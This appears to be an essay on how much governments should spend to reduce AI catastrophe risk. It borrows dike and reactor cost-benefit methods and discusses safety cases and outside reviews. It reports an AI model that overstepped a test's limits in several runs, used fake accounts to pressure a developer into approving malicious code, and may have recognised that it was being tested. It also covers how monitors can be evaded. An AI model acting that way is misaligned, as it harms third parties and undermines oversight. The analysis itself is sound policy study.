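
Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. If releasing the model only to trusted customers cut that added harm by 70%, the model would add $75 million a year.

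This calculation is similar to those dam engineers use, and a regulator could set a limit on the result. However, the inputs for cyberattacks are largely the researchers' own assumptions, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support any number. They don't estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, which could make a loss of human control more likely. Their threshold for that kind of AI depends instead on how fast AI is improving.

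Other researchers want AI developers to meet the same burden of proof as the nuclear industry. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers present positive evidence that risks are below set limits, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that current frameworks don't establish how safe is safe enough. Companies reply that they don't know how to comply with any limit on risk, according to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 webinar. Russell answered that regulators would not accept this reply from the makers of aircraft or medicines.

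### Copying the price per life

Even a very small change in the chance of extinction means a large change in expected deaths. The mathematician Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. A cost-benefit test can therefore justify a great deal of spending even if it counts a death in a catastrophe the same as any other death.

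Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the ordinary American test to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) to calculate a combined risk of 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They expect their package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of that risk.

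Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, this reduction saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. The implied cost per life saved is $2.2 million, or $4.3 million if future lives are discounted too.

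They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the cost. None of this depends on valuing future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion in the cautious case.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would go to biological defence, including a system to detect new pathogens in waste water, and only up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by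 1 in 65,000.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000

Suppose the yearly chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 1,000, and a set of safety measures would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The United States has about 340 million people, and each would have a 0.0009 lower chance of dying that year. With a VSL of $9 million, close to the figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used in 2022, this is worth

0.0009 × $9 million = $8,100 per person per year,

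or about $2.8 trillion for the whole country. It saves 306,000 American lives a year on average. Lives elsewhere are left out, so this is what the country would pay for its own safety.

The formula for the best dike height can then show whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough. The loss if everyone dies is 340 million × $9 million, or $3,060 trillion. If each tenfold cut in risk costs the same amount every year, the optimal probability is

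P* = yearly cost of a tenfold cut ÷ (2.30 × loss).

For P* to be 1 in 10,000, each tenfold cut in the probability has to cost about $700 billion a year. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then bring $2.8 trillion of benefit, while the next tenfold cut would bring only $275 billion.

The standard should be stricter if safety is cheaper. If each tenfold cut in risk cost $70 billion a year, the optimum would be 1 in 100,000. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million would be the optimum only if each cut cost about $70 million a year, which is less than Slootjes and Wagenaar's estimate of €76 million as the one-off cost for a single Dutch dike. If each cut cost $700 billion a year, going from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million would cost $23 billion per American life saved.

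### Why the VSL stops working

The VSL describes what people would pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death can't pay $9 million to avoid certain death. Even a 1% risk is too large to value by simple multiplication, which gives $90,000, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

The higher prices per life saved paid for other hazards become unaffordable much sooner. The Groningen sea dike costs at least $110 million per life saved. Paying that for 306,000 lives a year would cost $34 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces. A government can pay that much to prevent a few expected deaths on one stretch of coast, but it can't pay that much to protect everyone at once.

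A bounded method has to allow for the fact that each further dollar hurts more to give up. The economic model that Jones uses does this by making the usefulness of a year's consumption c equal to a constant minus 1/c. When a person's consumption halves, the next dollar lost matters four times as much. A person with consumption y will pay an amount w up to the point where the loss equals the value of the added safety:

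1/(y − w) − 1/y = risk reduction × VSL / y².

Let a be the simple VSL payment divided by y. The solution is then

share of consumption paid = a / (1 + a).

This is almost the same as multiplying by the VSL when the risk is small, and it approaches but never exceeds 100% of consumption as the risk grows. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so in the worked example a is 8,100 / 56,000, or 0.145. The person would pay 12.6% of consumption, or $7,100, and the national total falls from $2.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion. If a tenfold cut in risk costs $700 billion a year, the optimal standard hardly changes, moving from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,300.

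This still treats every American as average. People with low incomes could pay much less than $7,100, so the actual sum would depend on how the government divided the cost.

### How far the answer moves with the probability

The example's 1 in 1,000 a year roughly matches Ord's estimate of 10% over a century. Many prominent people in AI give the same figure or higher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Whitworth reports estimates of 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 20% from Elon Musk. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News (2026).

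These figures don't all describe the same event. Amodei's covers things going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which might leave most people alive. Broader surveys give lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Shulman and Thornley warn that answers to an earlier survey of this kind changed implausibly with small differences in phrasing. At the low end, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 in a 2022 tournament, before the release of ChatGPT.

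The next table shows what a tenfold cut in each risk would be worth to Americans. Hinton and Amodei gave no period, so the table treats their estimates as covering 20 years. It also treats all the risk as a risk that everyone dies.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Value using the VSL | Value using the bounded method | Bounded value as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 50% | 1 in 30 | $92 trillion | $16 trillion | 54% |
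| Amodei, upper figure of 25% | 1 in 70 | $39 trillion | $13 trillion | 44% |
| Amodei, lower figure of 10% | 1 in 190 | $14 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 28% |
| Ord, 10% over a century | 1 in 1,000 | $2.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 8.3% |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | $138 billion | $137 billion | 0.5% |

The bounded value at the top is more than 100 times the value at the bottom. Disagreements about the VSL or the discount rate matter far less. The choice of period also matters. If Hinton's 50% applied to a century instead of 20 years, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 145.

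### Jones's estimate of the best amount to spend

The most that people would pay for a tenfold cut is not the amount a government should spend, because the money might achieve much less. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, includes this in a model. People choose what share s of GDP to spend on safety each year for T years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The remaining risk is

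(1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T),

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that part removed by spending one full year's GDP. In the baseline case, δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Even unlimited spending could therefore only lower the risk to 0.5%. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

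He finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, the best amount averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of the draws because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

These results appear too high for the stated inputs. Spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs the average person about $88,000, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, since the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats the spending as lasting one year instead of ten. With this corrected, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend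 is zero.

The corrected model still supports large spending if the risk is higher. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the best level of spending is 1% of GDP when the risk over the decade is about 2.6%, 8.3% when it is 5%, and 15.8% when it is 10%. Many expert estimates are in this range or above it, at least if most of the danger comes soon. Ord's 10% over a century is about 1% per decade, which would justify no spending in this model unless safety measures worked better than Jones assumes or the benefits to future generations were included.

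The abstract of Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk can be justified in most of the cases he considers. It also gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the model's units. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year when spread over 20 years. The 5% figure assumes that the spending removes the whole risk.

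Jones compares these amounts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of around 0.3% gave up about 4% of GDP. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also a loose guide to willingness to pay, because 1.3 million Americans died anyway and nobody chose to give up 4% in exchange for a known reduction in risk.

### What is being spent now

Totals for AI safety spending are scarce and count different things. Shulman and Thornley cite $20 million in grants from a single research programme at the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Britain committed an initial £100 million that year to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, for testing models as well as research. Spending inside companies is harder to count, because much of the work that makes a model safer, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, also makes it easier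 to sell.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), compares current funding with Jones's figures, which it converts to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. A shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude implies that current funding is less than $1.5 billion a year. The post's upper figure is meant to represent 8% of GDP, but that would be about $2.3 trillion.

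The final table puts the amounts on one scale, using an American GDP of $29 trillion.

| Spending | Per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation grants for AI safety, 2023 | $20 million | 0.00007% |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | Up to $1 billion | 0.003% |
| Dutch dike programme, scaled to the American economy | $40 billion | 0.14% |
| Jones's lower figure | $290 billion | 1% |
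| Output given up during Covid-19 | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| Most that people would pay to go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $2.4 trillion | 8.3% |
| Jones's baseline result, before correction | $4.6 trillion | 15.8% |

Small budgets are easy to justify on these figures if the money has any real effect on the risk. At a VSL of $9 million, spending $1 billion a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of everyone's death by 1 in 3 million. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the spending has to remove only a three-thousandth of it, whereas $290 billion a year would have to remove almost a tenth. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, $290 billion a year would be too much even if it removed the entire risk, because removing it would be worth only about $150 billion a year to Americans.

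## Where the comparison between engineered protection and AI holds and fails

The calculations for AI treated safety as something a government can buy in known amounts, like dike height. The ways this assumption fails can bias the answer in different directions. An AI catastrophe could leave nobody to rebuild, which is a reason to spend more than the dike formulas suggest. Competition between countries and the speed of AI development reduce what any one government gets for its money. Other differences, such as the lack of records and of a reliable way to prove that a model is safe, mostly widen the range of reasonable answers.

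### Flood records and AI failures

Dutch engineers could use tide gauge records to calculate how often extreme water levels occur, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Expert estimates of the yearly chance that AI kills everyone range from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 20,000.

Flood engineers also had to extrapolate far beyond their data. Van Dantzig had reliable tide levels only from 1888 onwards, and conceded that there were no grounds to assume the same curve would hold in the long run. His results also depended on which storms he counted. With all high tides included, each extra 21 cm of height halved how often the sea reached that level. When statisticians used only storms that had followed a narrow band of tracks, it took 25 cm to halve the frequency. For a level two metres above one that the sea reaches once in 50 years, the first figure gives a yearly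 chance of about 1 in 37,000 and the second about 1 in 13,000.

Analysts likewise estimated the risk from reactors before fuel had melted in any large power reactor. Judging by later accidents, the American study of 1975 underestimated that risk by a factor of about five. The highest and lowest estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 600.

Both groups could learn from smaller events. Engineers can learn something about rare storms from those that cause ordinary high tides, and pumps and generators fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates. AI systems also have smaller failures. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the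 limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That sample is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

To estimate the chance of catastrophe, an analyst would also need to know how often such an action does serious damage, how often people fail to stop it, and how often the damage then becomes irreversible. Nobody has data on these later steps comparable to what a nuclear analyst can get by testing a diesel generator a few hundred times.

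Uncertainty of this kind tends to raise the average estimate of risk, which is the one that matters for spending. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 960, close to Ord's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 in 100 estimate that this person considers unlikely. The same arithmetic can justify nearly any budget if people give some weight to an extreme figure without evidence, so an analyst who uses an average should show how much of it depends on the highest estimate.

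### What a unit of safety work buys

On van Dantzig's figures, raising a dike by another 27 cm halved the chance of a flood and cost about 11 million guilders. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) similarly measured AI safety progress in halvings of risk. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers its monthly chance. A company that used all its compute (its chips and data centres) for safety research would halve that chance every 2.9 months.

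Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows. Meeting the limit requires halving the danger 5.8 times, which takes 17.2 months of research. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the company can delay another 12 before a rival overtakes it, for a total of 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. The true minimum is higher, because the company also needs compute to develop the model.

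Van Dantzig's 27 cm came from fifty years of tide records, whereas Gan fitted the 2.9 months to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, estimates what would happen if a company moved compute from its customers to safety research. Customers would receive 11.5% less service over the same period than they otherwise would have, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P), which falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The cuts are similar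 because the model assumes that a given amount of knowledge always lowers the hazard by the same proportion, so the two results are not separate evidence that the research works.

Tests of real models don't yet provide a better figure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The money spent on training bought some safety if improved training explains the better behaviour, but it may have bought none if the newer models had recognised that they were being evaluated.

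Some philosophers doubt that more money would help much. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the bottlenecks that limit safety mechanisms also limit attempts to repair the damage when those mechanisms fail, so further effort may never overcome the bottlenecks. Ordinary precautions can still be valuable on this view, except where they encourage companies to build more powerful systems sooner. If the argument is right, then in van Dantzig's terms the risk curve would level off above zero, and any spending past that point would be wasted.

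A result from computer security limits how much to spend even when the effect of the money is unknown. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the control of AI agents. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Van Dantzig's curve gives the same limit. Let E be the expected yearly loss without protection and c the yearly cost of dividing the risk by e. Spending z a year leaves an expected loss of E · e^(−z/c), and the total cost is smallest when

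z = c · ln(E/c).

The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(E/c) ÷ (E/c), which peaks at 1/e. The share is small when safety is cheap, because a little spending buys nearly all the protection worth having, and also when safety is very expensive, because little of it is worth buying. In van Dantzig's simple case E/c was 118, so the best dike heightening cost 4% of the expected loss, excluding its fixed cost.

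If AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the expected loss of American lives is worth $3.06 trillion a year at $9 million each. The best amount to spend then depends on the unknown cost of a tenfold cut in risk:

| Yearly cost of a tenfold cut | Best yearly spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $140 billion | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
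| $700 billion | $700 billion | 23% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $2.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 37% | 1 in 2,700 |
| $5 trillion | $745 billion | 24% | 1 in 1,400 |
| $8 trillion | Nothing | 0% | 1 in 1,000 |

So even a government that knows nothing about the effect of its spending can rule out paying more than $1.1 trillion a year, or about 4% of GDP, to address this level of risk. Jones's uncorrected result for a similar risk, 15.8% of GDP, is about four times that ceiling, which is further evidence of an error in the units.

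The ceiling doesn't hold if safety work achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. If $2 trillion a year would remove the whole risk and any smaller sum would do nothing, paying $2 trillion would still be worthwhile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes, even more favourably, that the payment guarantees a good outcome, though nobody is offering such a guarantee. On that assumption, it finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year, even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

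### A hazard that can respond to its defences

Storms do not get stronger when the Dutch raise their dikes, but criminals who use AI look for gaps in its safeguards, and an AI system can itself work around a control. XenoSpectrum reports that in one of the AISI runs, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The approval requirement was supposed to keep such code out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two related limitations: its models may recognise tests more often, and have greater hidden abilities, than the company believes.

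Multiplying failure probabilities is unreliable when an attacker can look for weaknesses that safeguards share. Suppose two automated monitors each miss 1 in 20 harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1 in 400 gets past both. But if a hacker or an AI system searches for actions that neither monitor recognises, 1 in 20 or more could get past both. An analyst who assumed independence would then overstate the protection by a factor of at least 20 and greatly understate the cost per life saved by the second monitor.

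Engineers have partial answers to this. Nuclear analysts already allow for shared causes of failure, such as contaminated fuel that disables both generators. Van Dantzig's most cautious calculation gave every unknown constant its most harmful realistic value. That assumption was too pessimistic for the sea, but it suits an intelligent opponent much better.

Reactors are a closer comparison to AI than dikes are, because the company that builds a reactor also creates the danger, and a regulator can refuse it a licence. That makes delay a possible safety measure. If a few months' delay would reduce the risk more cheaply than another $100 billion of research, a government should spend less and restrict more. However, Gan points out that a pause removes the danger of training a more powerful model but not the danger from models already in use.

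The United States has no equivalent of a reactor licence for AI. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

### Proving that a system is safe enough

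A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A nuclear operator's safety case has to convince a regulator, which can inspect the plant, demand further analysis and withhold permission. AI companies have begun to write similar documents, but they set the requirements themselves.

An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). It examines whether misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concludes that the risk is very low but not fully negligible.

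The August 2026 report divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is unknown to the company. Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If, for illustration, the first phrase means a 2% chance and the second a 60% chance, the probability that severe misalignment exists and nothing would prevent the harm is 0.02 × 0.4, or 1 in 125. A catastrophe would still require models that are able and inclined to cause one.

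METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, took a similar view of the argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

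A reactor safety case doesn't rule out a meltdown either. It is meant to show that a meltdown is rarer than a stated target, and Anthropic had no such target to meet. The terms of the review were also much weaker than those of a nuclear inspection. The three reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, used only the company's internal version of the report, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, although the company removed nothing.

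The evidence on automated research, in which AI systems develop their successors, has similar gaps. In May 2026, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that the risk from its earlier models was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

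By November, Anthropic had given METR much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help competitors.

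More audits of this kind may be premature. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather companies and outside investigators published far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists could judge it.

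Testing alone can't show that a model meets a strict limit. If Mythos 5 had behaved well in all 43 runs, that would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its misbehaviour rate was below about 7%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result is valid only if the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Dutch engineers also overestimated the safety of many river dikes for decades, but once they studied the soil, they could see the error and correct it. Research that made it possible to find and correct similar errors about AI would be worth paying for even if it did not make any model safer. In Gan's model, keeping the risk under the limit costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services when the regulator has to allow for the possibility that safety research is unproductive. If the regulator knew the research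 was as productive as the scenario assumes, the cost could fall to 4.1%.

### When too little is left to rebuild

The formula for dike height treats the loss in a flood as a fixed sum, which Van Dantzig knew was wrong for the worst floods. The more land a country loses, the fewer resources it has left to move and feed people, find them work and reclaim the land. He therefore drew a curve in which the loss rises with the flooded area, then jumps sharply at an unknown point where the remaining resources are too small for recovery. Beyond that point the curve levels off towards a maximum, where "the whole national existence becomes impossible".

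He could not estimate where the jump came or how large it was, so he left it out of the formula. Including it would raise the optimal dike height moderately. If the jump tripled the loss, the optimal flood probability would be a third as high, and the Dutch would have to add 42 cm to the dike at a cost of about 18 million guilders.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be at the far end of this curve. The earlier calculations counted only the lives of Americans alive today. If the loss of all future generations made the event a thousand times worse, the optimal yearly probability would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. If every tenfold cut in the probability costs $700 billion, the best amount to spend would rise only fourfold, from $700 billion to $2.8 trillion a year, or almost 10% of GDP. If the risk instead levels off as spending rises, even that much would not be enough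 to reach the new target.

Recovery also depends on outside help. The Dutch cost-benefit study added so little for people's aversion to ruin only because it assumed the government would repay most of each household's loss. After a global catastrophe, no unaffected region would be left to pay.

Many AI accidents would fall well short of the jump in van Dantzig's curve. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be a national disaster, but the country would recover and could tighten its rules afterwards, as the Netherlands did after 1953. The standards for dams and dikes apply to events of that size with little adjustment. The case for spending more than those standards imply concerns the small share of scenarios from which nobody could recover or learn.

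### One country's dikes and everyone's risk

A country that raises its dikes keeps most of the benefit and needs nobody's permission. It can't protect itself from AI risk on its own, because a model built abroad could still cause the catastrophe.

Suppose the United States and another country each account for half of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk. If the United States makes its own AI ten times safer, the total risk falls only to about 1 in 1,800. That reduction is worth $1.4 trillion a year to Americans, half of what it would be worth if both countries did the same. Even perfect safety at home would leave a risk of 1 in 2,000, so no American law could achieve a limit of 1 in 10,000 on its own. Part of the gain would disappear if strict rules also helped the other country take the lead and its companies were more careless.

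How long a country can safely wait depends on its lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Companies face the same pressure from each other. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. One criticism of Anthropic that Mowshowitz lists is that its current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that a company at the frontier can do more to raise standards across the industry.

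Engineered protection can also depend on other countries. The Rhine flows into the Netherlands from Germany, and fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe. Governments still regulate their own dikes and reactors because this removes much of the danger to their people. In the two-country example, American action alone also removes almost half of the risk.

The national calculation also errs in the opposite direction. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a test that counts only their lives ignores 96% of the deaths that American spending would prevent. A smaller country has even less reason to pay on its own. The Netherlands would count only one in 450 of the lives it helped to save. An agreement to share the cost would therefore justify much more total spending than countries would choose separately. Cotra likewise expects lasting safety to require common technical standards,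 enforced across the industry and between countries.

### Standards for decades and models for months

Dutch law allows twelve years between reviews of the dike standards, but AI models change within months. The METR review of November 2026 covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared almost four months later.

The faster a danger grows, the sooner it cancels a safety improvement. Expected flood losses in central Holland grew by 4.4% a year in the half-century after 1953. At that rate, growth would take more than 50 years to cancel a tenfold improvement in safety. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. If the danger grew equally fast, the same improvement would last about 20 months.

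A measure that costs $1 billion and lasts 50 years costs about $47 million a year at 4% interest. If it lasts 20 months, it costs about $620 million a year, so each life saved costs 13 times as much. This weakens the case for safeguards that work on only one model, such as filters tuned to its particular weaknesses, and strengthens the case for research whose results carry over to later models. In the main calculations, Gan assumes that safety knowledge carries over in this way. The guarantee becomes harder to keep if that knowledge loses value as models change.

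Fast change also makes it hard to keep a standard fixed. Anthropic updated its thresholds for both automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next. The Dutch avoid part of this problem by keeping the limit on individual risk fixed and using new flood simulations to update the requirements for each dike. An AI regulator could likewise fix the tolerable risk in law and let its technical staff revise the tests with each generation of models.
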